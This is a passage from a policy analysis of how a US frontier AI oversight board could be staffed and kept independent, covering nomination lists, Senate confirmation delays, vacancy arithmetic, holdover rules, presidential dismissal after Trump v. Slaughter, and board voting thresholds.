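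Frontier AI has no equivalent of the bar, which every practising lawyer in Missouri has to join, so Congress would have to name the organisations that write the list of nominees. Many of the people qualified to join those organisations work for the companies that the board would oversee. A federal list would probably also have to be advisory, since a binding one would take away part of the president's nominating power.

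### A foundation, with a veto for regulators

Accounting standard-setters put another body between the industry and the board. Their arrangement took more than thirty years to develop.

Until 1973, a board of part-time members who kept their jobs, mostly at accounting firms, set American accounting standards. The Financial Accounting Standards Board then replaced it. The trustees of a separate foundation appointed the new board's seven full-time members, who had to cut ties with their employers. Also in 1973, professional accounting bodies from several countries set up the International Accounting Standards Committee in London. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) says the committee was "a club" for its first quarter-century.

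The SEC declined to recognise the club's standards unless it changed. In 2001 the club became a board whose members gave up their positions at firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 the foundation accepted a monitoring board of public authorities, including the SEC and the European Commission. The monitoring board has a veto over who becomes a trustee of the foundation, and the trustees then choose the standard-setting board. Gadinis mistakenly describes the veto as applying to members of the standard-setting board. The American foundation is not subject to a formal veto of this kind, but the SEC can stop recognising its standards.

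Anyone who wanted to take over the international board would first have to win a majority of the trustees and then a majority of the board. In the numbers the foundation has used, 22 trustees serve three-year terms and 14 board members serve five-year terms. If nobody gets a second term, about seven trustees leave each year, so a new group needs two annual rounds of appointments to win 12 of the 22 places. About three board members leave each year, so the new trustees then need three more rounds to fill eight of the 14 seats. The whole process takes five rounds, or more if trustees or board members are reappointed.

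Outsiders would find even this difficult, because the trustees choose their own successors. The regulators can reject candidates but cannot nominate their own, so they would struggle to take control of the board, though they could easily stall it. The monitoring board decides by consensus, so a single authority could delay an appointment.

Governments can still put pressure on the board without changing its members. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, the European Union threatened to write its own exception to a rule on how banks valued their assets. The international accounting board changed the rule within days, without its usual public consultation. On 12 March 2009, members of Congress told the chairman of the American accounting board that they would legislate unless it relaxed a similar rule, and the board did so three weeks later. Both boards had independent members, and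 neither had lost a seat. A board whose standards have force only because governments recognise them will find such threats hard to ignore.

Gadinis wants a standards board of this kind for AI, with auditors to check that the labs comply. He thinks the model would spare the labs a regulator whom the president could dismiss at will. This would work only as long as the government did not make recognition conditional on getting the standards it wanted.

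### A board that fills its own vacancies

A board can also choose its own members, with no higher authority over it. This prevents politicians from taking it over by appointing its members, but a majority of directors can still entrench their own views. If three of five directors agree with one another, they can fill every vacancy with people like themselves, and the board will be unanimous once the other two directors' terms end. If one of the three leaves first, the remaining four may split two against two over the replacement, leaving the seat empty.

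When OpenAI's nonprofit board had legal control of the company, its directors elected new directors and could remove existing ones. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, removed him from the board, and removed Greg Brockman as chairman.

The four directors had every formal power they needed to dismiss Altman, but he returned as chief executive within five days. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, unless the directors resigned. Three of the four left the board, and two new directors joined as part of the deal that brought him back. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024. Gadinis takes what happened as proof that a charter cannot enforce itself. The episode also suggests that a board needs its own source of support, because these directors depended on staff and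 an investor who sided with Altman.

State attorneys general can intervene if a charity's directors neglect its purpose, and those of Delaware and California obtained safety commitments from OpenAI when it restructured in 2025. But attorneys general could hardly have acted within five days. An outside veto over new directors, like the one the accounting foundation accepted in 2009, would have slowed the change of board, but the employees could still have left.

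## Confirmation, delay and empty seats

A commissioner's seat may stay empty because the president nominates no one or because the Senate never confirms the nominee. At the beginning of December 2026, the SEC had two of its five members. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and other derivatives, had one of five.

### From selection to a seat

A nomination to an American commission normally goes through four steps.

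1. The White House picks a candidate and sends the nomination to the Senate. For seats that the president's party may not hold, the opposition's Senate leader usually suggests names.
2. A Senate committee questions the candidate and votes on whether to send the nomination to the full chamber. The Banking Committee handles the SEC, the Agriculture Committee the CFTC, and the Environment and Public Works Committee the NRC.
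3. The nomination joins a list of business called the Executive Calendar. If no senator objects, the Senate can confirm the candidate without a recorded vote. If anyone objects, the majority leader has to ask for cloture, a vote to limit debate, and wait two working days for it.
4. After cloture, which needs a simple majority, senators can debate most posts for up to two more hours. Then they vote on the candidate.

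If the Senate has not finished by the time a new Congress begins, the nomination generally goes back to the White House.

The president can keep a seat empty by not nominating anyone. Jaime Lizárraga, a Democrat, left the SEC in January 2025, and almost two years later Trump had still not nominated anyone for his seat. On 10 July 2026 the White House said it had asked Senate Democrats for names and received none (Supple and Kernisky, 2026, *Low Tide at the SEC*). Even if that is right, Trump could still have nominated any independent or Democrat.

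A committee can stop a nomination by not voting on it. Soyoung Ho reports in *SEC Left Without Democratic Commissioners After Crenshaw’s Departure* that Caroline Crenshaw, the SEC's last Democrat, left on 2 January 2026 because the Banking Committee had not voted on her second term, which the crypto industry strongly opposed. An industry can block a candidate more easily this way than on the Senate floor, because no senator has to vote against the candidate in public.

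A committee needs only a majority to approve a nominee. At one session in 2026, the Commerce Committee approved a nominee for the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, by 28 votes to 0. It approved two nominees for the Consumer Product Safety Commission by 15 to 13, on party lines (Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances 7 Bills, 6 Nominations*).

On the floor, one senator can slow a nomination with a hold, a notice that he or she will object to confirming it without a recorded vote. A hold is weaker than a veto, but it causes delay because the majority leader must then spend time on cloture, and there are far more nominees than days. The Congressional Research Service's *Consideration of Nominations En Bloc* (2025) explains that each nominee considered individually needs two floor votes. Confirming 48 people that way would take 96 votes and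 up to 96 hours of debate.

Before 2013, the Senate confirmed the vast majority of nominees without a recorded vote. That share fell to 37% in 2023 and 2024, and to zero in the first nine months of 2025.

### Pairing and group votes

The custom of confirming a Republican and a Democrat together grew out of the minority's power to object. A Senate leader who wanted to confirm a package of nominees quickly needed all 100 senators to agree, so the minority could refuse until the package included its own candidates. Confirming both nominees together also prevented either party from getting its own nominee confirmed and then breaking its promise to confirm the other's.

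In September 2025 Senate Republicans changed the procedure so that a simple majority could confirm a group of nominees at once. The majority leader submits a resolution listing the names. The Senate votes to limit debate on the resolution and votes to adopt it, then does the same for the nominees. The process takes about four votes over roughly ten days, however many names are on the list. A 2023 plan by the Democrat Amy Klobuchar would have capped each group at ten, but the Republican version has no cap, according to Axios' *Senate GOP invokes "nuclear option" to confirm batches of Trump nominees* (2025).

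Ballotpedia's *Senate Republicans invoke nuclear option to change nomination rules* reports that the change affects about 1,200 posts. Most judges are exempt, as are 21 senior officials on the top rung of the federal pay scale. Of those 21, only the chairman of the Federal Reserve sits on a multi-member board. If Congress wanted the Senate to consider nominees to a frontier AI board one at a time, it could put the board's seats on the same rung, though a later majority could reinterpret the Senate's rules again.

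The Senate has confirmed Doug Weaver of the NRC both individually and as part of a group. In December 2025 it confirmed him on his own by 71 votes to 29, with support from some Democrats (Bloomberg Government's *Nuclear Commission Gains Fifth Member With Weaver Confirmation* (2025)). His term had only six months left, so Trump nominated him again. The Senate then confirmed him in a group of nearly 50 nominees, by 46 to 43 (ExchangeMonitor's *Weaver sworn in as commissioner for a new term* (2026)). A senator who liked Weaver but disliked the rest of the group could not vote for him alone, so the second vote is a poor measure of his support.

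Presidents still pair nominees from the two parties, but for a while the minority party could not insist on it. On 12 November 2026, nine days after Democrats won the Senate, Trump nominated a Republican and a Democrat to each of the two market regulators. The two Democrats were the first he had nominated to either agency since he returned to office (Almazora, 2026, *Trump nominates Johnson, Levine to fill SEC’s empty commission seats*). The Banking Committee approved the SEC pair, Kristin Johnson and Steven Levine, by 24 to 0.

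Senate procedure did not require Trump to offer the Democrats anything, because Republicans could still have confirmed their own nominees without them. On 3 December Republicans won a cloture vote on another group by 51 to 36 with no Democratic votes, according to Yeas & Nays' *An executive resolution authorizing the en bloc consideration in Executive Session* (2026). Trump may have been preparing for the new Senate, or looking for Democratic help with a crypto bill that had fallen short of 60 votes in September.

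### How long confirmation takes

The Senate took an average of 49 days to confirm a nominee in Ronald Reagan's first term and 193 days under Joe Biden, according to the Center for Presidential Transition, part of the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service. In Trump's second term, the average was 161 days as of September 2025, even though his party controlled the Senate (SAN's *Senate GOP goes ‘nuclear’ to move Trump nominations past Democrats*).

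These averages cover ambassadors and department officials as well as commissioners, and they omit the time a president takes to choose a nominee, which was the longer part of the delay at the SEC. Crenshaw's seat had been empty for 314 days when Trump nominated Johnson, and the committee approved her 19 days later. The two Democratic seats stayed empty through most of 2026 because Trump had nominated nobody, so faster Senate procedures could not have helped.

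### A formula for empty seats

Suppose a board has *n* seats with fixed terms of *T* years, and each successor arrives *d* years late. If members must leave on time, each seat is empty for *d* years out of every *T*, so

average number of empty seats = *n* × *d* ÷ *T*.

A board with five seats, five-year terms and a one-year delay in filling each vacancy has, on average, 5 × 1 ÷ 5, or one, empty seat. If one term ends each year, as at the NRC and the SEC, exactly one seat is empty at all times, because each successor arrives just as the next member leaves.

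On a board of this shape, the average number of empty seats equals the delay in years. At Biden's average confirmation delay of 193 days, or 0.53 years, one seat would be empty a little over half the time. If the president also took six months to choose each nominee, about one seat would be empty all year round. In the earlier model of industry influence, a single vacancy tripled the industry's chance of blocking a rule.

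The formula assumes that terms end on fixed dates, so a successor who arrives late serves only the rest of the term. If each new member instead served a full five years from the day of arrival, each seat would be empty for one year in six, and the average number of empty seats would fall to 0.83. But the terms would gradually lose their even spacing, and several could end in the same year.

A larger omission is that the formula doesn't count early departures. Between 2 January and 5 December 2026, the SEC had an average of 2.2 empty seats. Expiring terms alone would produce that average only if every successor arrived more than two years late. The formula is therefore better used as a minimum than as a forecast.

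### Holdover rules and whom they favour

Many commissions let members stay on for a while after their terms end if nobody has replaced them. An SEC commissioner can stay for about 18 months. NRC commissioners must leave when their terms end, so when Chairman David Wright's term ended in June 2025, the agency had no chairman until the Senate confirmed him again.

If members may stay for up to *h* years after their terms end, a seat is empty only for the part of the delay that exceeds *h*. The average number of empty seats becomes *n* × (*d* − *h*) ÷ *T*, or zero if the successor arrives within the holdover period. The table applies this formula to five seats with five-year terms.

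| Delay before each successor | Empty seats, no holdovers | Empty seats, 18-month holdovers | Members serving past their terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 year | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 years | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 years | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

An 18-month holdover prevents vacancies caused by the Senate confirmation delays that are now typical. It also shortens the successor's service if terms end on fixed dates. A commissioner who stays the full 18 months after a five-year term serves six and a half years, which leaves the successor three and a half.

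Letting members stay after their terms end favours whichever coalition chose them. The Democrat Caroline Crenshaw's term ended in June 2024, but she remained on the SEC for almost the whole first year of Trump's second presidency. The Republican Hester Peirce then stayed for nearly 16 months after her own term ended in June 2025. A senator who prefers the sitting member to the nominee has a reason to stall the confirmation. A president who likes the sitting member has a reason to nominate nobody, and a member who hopes for another term has a reason to keep the president happy.

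A new alliance may already have to wait up to three years for a majority on a five-member frontier AI board. If the alliance's opponents in the Senate delayed every successor's confirmation by 18 months while the old members stayed on, the wait could reach four and a half years.

### Three commissions in 2025 and 2026

| | SEC | CFTC | NRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest members | 2, from October 2026 | 1, from September 2025 | 3, from August to December 2025 |
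| Who remained | Two Republicans | One Republican | One Republican and two Democrats |
| Members needed to act | 3, or everyone in office if there are fewer | No minimum | 3 |
| Who sets that number | The SEC | Congress | Congress |

Five CFTC commissioners left during 2025 (Paul Weiss, *CFTC Enforcement 2025 Year in Review*). Caroline Pham was the only member from September to December, and Michael Selig has been the only one since he replaced her. The law sets no quorum and provides that a vacancy "shall not impair the right of the remaining Commissioners" to use all the agency's powers (Katten, *Can There Be Only One*). House Democrats complained in April 2026 that having a single commissioner undermined the agency's bipartisan structure. Selig answered that he could not slow down his rulemaking while four seats were vacant (Washington Examiner, *CFTC Chairman Michael Selig vows to continue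 financial rulemaking despite vacancies*, 2026). The CFTC began eight rulemakings from June to mid-July.

When the CFTC had only a chairman, the futures industry's trade association urged the White House to fill the empty seats, citing the value of varied expertise and opinions and of durability (FIA's *CFTC chair pushes future proof derivatives oversight*). Firms that spend money complying with a rule have reason to worry that the next lone chairman will reverse it.

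Three Republicans ran the SEC without any Democrats from January 2026. In July they had an agenda of 38 items, including new rules for crypto assets, and in September they proposed removing one of the ways shareholders can put proposals on company ballots. Peirce's departure on 2 October left only the chairman, Paul Atkins, and Mark Uyeda.

Congress never set a quorum for the SEC, so the commission wrote its own. A 1995 rule set the quorum at three members but allowed two to act if only two were in office, and a federal appeals court upheld it. Under that rule, if one of the two had to step aside from a case, the other could not decide it. On 30 September 2026, two days before Peirce left, the commission changed this with *Commission Quorum Requirement*, which lets a single commissioner act when every other member in office is disqualified. The commission classed the change as internal management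 and adopted it without public comment.

Benjamin Schiffrin of Better Markets, which campaigns for tighter financial regulation, argued that the change cleared a path for several pending rules (Green, 2026, *SEC quorum rule could fast-track RIA performance fee proposal*). One proposal would let advisers to registered funds charge performance fees of up to 20% of net gains. But Atkins and Uyeda must still agree on matters where neither is disqualified. In the earlier model, an industry would get a rule it wanted from these two 4% of the time but could block one it disliked 36% of the time. If one official decided alone, both figures would be 20%.

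The NRC could lose fewer members before it had to stop work. Trump dismissed the Democrat Christopher Hanson in June 2025, and the Republican Annie Caputo resigned on 1 August. The three remaining members were exactly the quorum the law requires, so any one of them could have halted the commission by leaving. Two were Democrats, so the commission had a Democratic majority under a Republican president for four months. The Senate confirmed Ho Nieh in November and Weaver in December, both with Democratic support, bringing the commission back to five members by 22 December. It then planned more than 75 rulemakings, according to Morgan Lewis' *With a New Chair and Full Commission, NRC Enters 2026* (2026).

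The NRC probably recovered faster because the president needed it. His administration wanted more nuclear power, nobody can operate a new commercial reactor without the commission's licence, and the commission cannot act with fewer than three members. At the SEC and the CFTC, his appointees could carry out his policies with the other seats empty. Three agencies are too few to prove that the quorum made the difference, and the Democratic majority gave him another reason to hurry. But the comparison suggests that vacancies lead to stalemate only when the law sets a minimum number of members. Otherwise, a commission can become close to a single-headed agency even though Congress never voted for that change.

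### A president and a Senate of different parties

From January 2027, Trump will need Democratic votes to confirm anyone Democrats oppose. Democratic committee chairs will decide which nominees get a hearing, and Elizabeth Warren will lead the Banking Committee. Republicans used the last months of their majority to move nominees faster, including by holding a rare nominations hearing during the October recess. Warren objected that this deprived senators of the chance to question the nominees (Roll Call's *Rare out-of-session hearing draws top Banking Democrat’s ire* (2026)). The Senate will still be able to vote on nominees in groups, but the Democratic leader will control who is on the lists.

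Pairing nominees from the two parties should work as well as it used to, since each party will again be able to block the other's nominees. What each side can get depends on what happens if they don't agree. If the Senate rejects everyone Trump nominates to the CFTC, Selig will keep running it alone. Democrats would therefore do better to accept the pair Trump nominated in November, one from each party, even though the commission would then have two Republicans and one Democrat.

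A new board for frontier AI would start with all its seats empty, and whether companies could release models in the meantime would affect who was appointed. Suppose a law created a board with five members and a fixed quorum of three, and Trump offered three Republicans and no Democrats. If companies could release models while the board had no members, a president who opposed regulation would lose nothing by waiting, and Democrats who wanted oversight would have to accept his nominees or have no oversight at all. If no company could release a new frontier model until the board approved it, the companies would press the White House to make a deal, and the Democrats could hold out for two nominees of their own choosing.

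### Ways to fill a seat on time

Congress could try automatic seating, under which a nominee takes office if the Senate has not voted by a deadline. Missouri's 60-day limit on its governor's choice of judges works similarly. But the Constitution's requirement of Senate consent is a serious obstacle for a federal board with power over companies, because courts would probably not treat silence as consent.

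A guaranteed vote would be safer. A nomination would go to the floor after, say, 90 days, whether or not the committee had acted. The Senate already has a weaker version for some minor posts. Those nominees skip the committee ten working days after supplying the required information, unless any senator asks for the nomination to go to committee. A guaranteed vote would have to drop that exception. A hostile majority could still vote no, but only openly.

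Acting members would fill empty seats at once. The general federal law on acting officials does not cover the members of most independent commissions, so Congress would have to write a new provision. If Congress let the president choose acting members, he would have little reason to send nominees to the Senate. Congress could instead name a career official in advance, such as the head of the agency's testing staff. That official would know the subject but might have to vote on the staff's own recommendations, under a chair who could influence the official's career.

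Holdovers need no new appointment and give nobody the power to choose a temporary member. They are the best of these remedies for ordinary Senate delays, provided the law limits them to about a year. That is long enough for a typical confirmation, and the limit gives the sitting member's allies less to gain by stalling. Holdovers don't fill seats left by resignations, which emptied most of the CFTC, and they only postpone the vacancy when a president refuses to nominate anyone. A quorum written into the law puts some pressure on such a president, but only if he wants decisions that the board alone can make.

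## Dismissal and independence after Trump v. Slaughter

The president may dismiss a member before their term ends. From 1935 until 29 June 2026, presidents needed a legal reason to dismiss members of most federal commissions, usually "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and could not do so just because they disliked a member's votes.

The precedent concerned William Humphrey, a conservative on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition. Franklin Roosevelt asked him to resign and, when he refused, fired him two years into a seven-year term. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the executor. It described the FTC's duties as mainly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative", so its members answered to Congress and the courts,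 and Congress could limit the president's power to remove them.

Presidents had some power over commissions even when members had for-cause protection. They usually chose the chair, influenced the budget and filled vacancies, and the FTC's priorities changed from one administration to the next. But a new president who wanted a different majority generally had to wait for terms to end or for members to leave.

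The Court began to narrow the precedent long before overruling it. *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010) concerned the board that oversees auditors. Only the SEC could dismiss the board's members, and only for cause, and the Court assumed that the president could dismiss SEC commissioners only for cause. The Court held that the two layers of protection together were unconstitutional and removed the board members' protection. The board kept its powers, but the SEC could now dismiss its members at will. In 2020 the Court also ended for-cause protection for the single head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

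### What the justices decided

In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

Chief Justice John Roberts began with the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one president, who must see that the laws are faithfully executed. No president can do that alone, so officers use his power on his behalf, and Roberts argued that a president can answer for their actions only if he can remove them. In his reading, the First Congress accepted this when it set up the first departments in 1789. The Court had also accepted it in a 1926 case about a postmaster.

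Roberts then reasoned that the FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues for penalties. *Humphrey's Executor* had covered only bodies with "no part of the executive power", so it could not protect Slaughter, and the majority overruled whatever remained of it. Her lawyers proposed letting Congress set reasonable limits on dismissal. Roberts answered that Congress could then put the Environmental Protection Agency, or most of the Justice Department, beyond the president's control.

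Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that the Constitution mentions no way of removing officials except impeachment. In her account, the 1789 debate settled that the president could dismiss someone without the Senate's consent, but not whether Congress could limit his reasons. Congress had been creating commissions whose members were protected from dismissal at will since 1887, and more than a dozen presidents had worked with the 1935 precedent. She agreed that accountability to the president was valuable, but said continuity and impartiality were too, and she thought Congress and the president should decide how to balance them.

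Roberts wrote for the majority that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. A frontier AI board that could block a model's release, fine a developer or write binding safety rules would plainly exercise that power, so the president could dismiss its members at will.

### The exception for the Federal Reserve

The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Cook* (2026) the same day. In August 2025, Trump had tried to remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the U.S. central bank, the Federal Reserve, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The Court voted 5–4 to let her stay in office while her lawsuit continued. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Court held that for-cause protection for Fed governors is constitutional,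 that a governor must get notice and a chance to respond before dismissal, and that courts can keep her in office while they consider the case. The Court did not decide whether Trump had good cause.

The court rejected the government's view that any concern about a governor's conduct or competence is sufficient cause for removal. The cause must imply "an unfitness for the place", as quoted by Paul Weiss, and must not be a way to get a "more congenial" replacement.

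The rule in *Slaughter* does not apply to the Fed because the majority treated the Fed as a successor to the First and Second Banks of the United States. Congress chartered those banks in 1791 and 1816 and gave them considerable freedom from the president. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in *Slaughter* but dissented in *Cook*, saw "serious tension" between the two decisions.

An AI board would have trouble using this exception, because the majority relied partly on the history of central banking, and no institution of the 1790s did anything much like testing AI models. The majority also reasoned that control of interest rates tempts politicians to accept a later disaster for an immediate gain, and the board's supporters could argue that safety decisions create the same temptation.

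### Which other bodies the ruling reaches

*Slaughter* ruled directly only on the FTC's commissioners, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will. A federal appeals court had already upheld dismissals at the National Labor Relations Board and the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears civil servants' appeals. The day after *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court refused to hear the former Merit Systems Protection Board member's case, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026).

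| Body | Protection against dismissal after June 2026 |
|---|---|
| FTC | None |
| Other commissions that make binding rules, decide cases or sue, such as the NRC | Probably none |
| Federal Reserve | For-cause protection, with notice and a chance to respond |
| Specialist courts outside the main judiciary, such as the Tax Court | Undecided |
| Bodies that only investigate or advise | Probably possible if Congress provides it |
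| Junior officers and civil servants | Undecided, though older rulings allow some protection |
| Private bodies such as FINRA | Outside the ruling if they are truly private |
| State agencies | Outside the ruling, and subject to each state's constitution |

The row on advice and investigation matters most for AI. Roberts accepted that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own functions, and he contrasted the power to sue with powers to investigate and inform. Congress could therefore probably give secure terms to the members of a panel that tested frontier models and reported the results. It would have to write that protection into the law, because an advisory role does not itself bring tenure, as Kennedy's dismissal of the vaccine committee showed. The panel would also have to remain purely advisory to stay outside the ruling in *Slaughter*.

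### How the threat of dismissal changes a vote

The ruling can help a president influence the board even if he fires no one. Suppose a board member thinks a new model is too dangerous to release, and the president wants it released. She has four years left in her term and believes that voting against him carries a one-in-two chance of dismissal. Opposing the release would therefore shorten her expected time in office by two years. She will oppose it only if she is willing to give up more than that to vote as she thinks right.

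More generally, a member with *L* years left who sees a probability *p* of dismissal expects to lose *p* × *L* years. For-cause protection kept *p* close to zero. Without it, a long term gives the president more leverage, because the member has more to lose. Six months before the end of her term, she would lose an average of only three months for the same vote. Members also differ in how much they mind dismissal. A professor who can return to a secure job may hardly care, and someone planning a political career might welcome the publicity.

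On a five-member board, small effects on individual members add up quickly. If three members want to block the release and two do not, the president needs only one of the three to give way. The table assumes that the three decide independently.

| Chance that each of the three gives way | Chance that the board no longer blocks the release |
|---|---|
| 10% | 27% |
| 20% | 49% |
| 30% | 66% |

The public would see an ordinary 3–2 vote and no dismissal. In reality, the members would watch one another, so firing one could frighten the other two and raise these figures. It could also make those two members more defiant.

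If the threat fails, the president can dismiss two of the three members who oppose him. This turns a 3–2 defeat into a 2–1 victory without requiring the Senate to confirm anyone, and the three remaining members are still a quorum at an agency such as the NRC.

A party limit does not prevent this, because it sets no minimum for either party. The FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans when Trump took office in January 2025. The Democratic chair resigned, as outgoing chairs customarily do, and the two dismissals left two Republicans and no Democrats, all without breaking the party limit. Justice Elena Kagan had warned in a dissent that such firings could "extinguish the agencies' bipartisanship and independence" (quoted in the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*). Nothing now stops a president from removing the other party's commissioners and leaving their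 seats vacant, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) points out.

The ruling also makes the Senate's custom of confirming nominees in pairs less useful to the opposition, because the president can dismiss its candidate right after confirmation. Senators could retaliate by blocking his later nominees, which may be enough to restrain a president who needs many more confirmations but would do less if he is content with the members he already has.

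### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission after Hanson

Trump fired Christopher Hanson from the NRC on 13 June 2025, a year before *Slaughter* and about four years before Hanson's term was due to end. Hanson said the dismissal was without cause. The legal protection still existed, but three weeks earlier the Supreme Court had allowed Trump to keep two dismissed members of other boards out of office while they sued. So even a commissioner with a good case could already expect to be out of office for a long time.

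The firing changed control of the commission. Before it, the NRC had three Democrats and two Republicans, and the next Democratic term to expire was Bradley Crowell's, in June 2027. Dismissing one commissioner allowed Trump's own appointees to gain a majority in December 2025, about eighteen months earlier.

Unlike the FTC, the NRC kept its remaining minority members, Democrats Crowell and Matthew Marzano. The NRC needs three members for a quorum, which gave Trump a reason not to remove them before he had replacements. But in September 2025 both told a Senate committee that they thought the administration could fire them too.

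Their testimony is evidence that commissioners felt the threat, but it does not show that either of them changed a vote. In May 2025 Trump ordered the NRC to license reactors faster, but Congress had already pushed for that in a bipartisan 2024 law. A Democrat who voted for faster licensing might have been afraid of being fired or might have agreed with the policy. A better test would compare votes before and after the firing on cases where the staff had raised similar safety objections.

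### Pressure on the people who run the tests

Board members depend on staff for evidence, so protection from dismissal is of limited use if someone can influence that evidence before they see it. In November 2026 the press reported a request for staff at the federal AI testing centre to report informally to the White House, although the centre is part of the Commerce Department.

There can be good reasons for such contact. If a test shows that a model can break into critical infrastructure, the president needs to know quickly. Nobody has shown that the White House used the arrangement to alter a result. But informal contact may leave no record, so outsiders could not tell whether an official had asked for a test's result or suggested what it should be.

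The staff's job security is also uncertain. In a concurring opinion in *Slaughter*, Justice Neil Gorsuch noted that a 2026 rule exempted tens of thousands more positions involving confidential or policy work from the usual civil service protections. The majority did not decide how far Congress may protect officials below the top of an agency. If Congress wants independent tests, it will have to consider who can dismiss the head of testing as carefully as who can dismiss the board.

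### The case for presidential control

Suppose the president cannot dismiss an AI board's members at will, and the board approves a model that then causes a disaster. Voters cannot remove the board, and the president can truthfully say that he inherited its members and had no power to replace them. Roberts quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that dividing executive power "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". If the president can dismiss the board at any time, he does not have this excuse. The same reasoning applies if an overcautious board keeps a valuable medical model off the market.

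Tenure also protects members whom industry has captured. Humphrey had close connections with lumber interests that had suffered bad publicity from an FTC investigation before he joined, according to a history Gorsuch cites. If AI companies won over three members of a protected board, the public might have to wait years for them to leave, even if it voted clearly for stricter oversight. A president who could dismiss them could break the companies' majority immediately, though he would still need the Senate to confirm their successors.

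A board that is independent of the president can still be subject to politics. Roberts cited an argument Kagan made as a scholar in 2001, that insulating officials from the president tends to increase Congress's influence over them. That influence often belongs to committee chairs, whom most Americans cannot vote for, whereas a president has at least won a national election. A president elected on a promise to regulate AI more strictly could fairly complain if a board opposed to stricter rules could resist for three years.

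These arguments are strong when the industry has captured the board and the president is still on the public's side, but much weaker when the industry has won over the president, who can then pass its wishes on to every member. Voters also judge a president on his whole record, not just on AI, and a second-term president will not face them again. If the test results are secret, voters may never learn that a president overruled the experts.

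Gorsuch also pointed out that Congress gave commissions broad powers to make rules and judge disputes when it believed no president would control them, and that one person can now direct them all. A company that has fallen out with the White House might survive one agency's investigation and then face a new rule or prosecution from another. It took only one department to suspend Anthropic's models. An AI board under the same president would give him another way to punish a developer or reward its rivals.

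### What could replace tenure

The simplest substitute is a public promise by the president to respect for-cause protection for the members of a new AI commission, an option Sunstein (2026) suggests in *The AI Regulatory Commission*. He concedes that nobody could enforce the promise but thinks it could still be important.

The SEC's history gives this idea some support. The statute never formally protected its commissioners from dismissal, as Gorsuch noted, yet they were generally independent in practice. But courts and presidents had long assumed that the protection existed, so the custom seemed to have legal backing. A promise made after *Slaughter* would have none, and it would not bind the next president, who would take office while many of the members were still serving. The promise would be worth more if the Senate obtained it in exchange for confirming the first members and was ready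 to block replacements if the president broke it.

Congress could also require the board to publish its reasons and the evidence behind them. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules of this kind. If staff had to publish their findings two weeks before the board votes, the president could still dismiss a member who agreed with the findings, but that would not keep them secret. The law could also require staff to log every contact with the White House about a model under test. Some evidence would have to stay classified or confidential, because publishing how a model helps to build a weapon would be dangerous. In those cases, staff could give the full findings to congressional committees and publish a summary.

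Published reasons would also give judges something to examine. A court can overturn a decision that ignores important evidence or breaks the board's own rules. But it cannot easily discover that a member voted out of fear, and it will often defer to an agency on technical predictions. Courts are also slow, as the vaccine panel's critics found, and AI developers move faster.

Court review helps more when a company needs the board's approval to release a model. A board that fears dismissal must then issue an approval to let the release through, and opponents can challenge that approval in court. If the company may release the model unless the board objects, the board can let it through by staying silent, which may leave no decision for a court to review. Congress could partly fix this by requiring a written decision on every frontier model within, say, 60 days. A court could then order a silent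 board to decide, but could not tell it what to decide.

Congress could also state in the founding law that certain powers, such as the power to ban a model, will lapse if a court strikes down the members' protection from dismissal. In earlier cases the Court removed the unlawful protection and left the agency's powers intact, as it did with the auditors' board in 2010. Without such a clause, a powerful board that Congress meant to be independent might come under the president's control. To take the powers back, Congress would probably have to override the veto of a president who had gained them. The drawback of the clause is that a developer could challenge the protection in court, win, and leave the country with no body able to stop a dangerous release.

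States can still protect board members from dismissal, because *Slaughter* limits only what Congress may do to the president's power. If its constitution allows, a state legislature could give members of an AI board fixed terms and for-cause protection, and the president could not dismiss them. But some governors have strong removal powers, and a state board would lack easy access to classified threat information. Congress could also override state AI laws, as several bills before it proposed, which would leave the board very little to decide even if its members kept their jobs.

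Private bodies put another layer between the president and the people who write the rules, which is part of their appeal for AI. The president cannot dismiss FINRA's governors, but he can dismiss the SEC commissioners who supervise FINRA and approve its rules, so he can still put pressure on FINRA through them. The auditors' board is more exposed to this pressure because the SEC can also dismiss its members at will. Before *Slaughter*, an SEC commissioner who refused to pass on the president's wishes to that board could expect to finish the term.

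## Voting rules, the chair and deadlock

A board with every seat filled and every member secure in the job can still be unable to act if the law requires more votes than any group of members can gather. How often this happens depends on how many votes are needed and how much the members disagree.

### How a voting threshold blocks change

In a simple model, a five-member board votes on rules for frontier AI that range from 0 (loosest) to 10 (strictest). The members' favourite rules are at 1, 2, 5, 8 and 9, and each member votes for whichever of two rules is closer to their favourite.

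If three votes are enough to change a rule, the board settles on 5. The members at 5, 8 and 9 will vote to tighten any rule below 5, and those at 1, 2 and 5 will vote to loosen any rule above 5. Once the rule is at 5, no three members agree on which way to move it.

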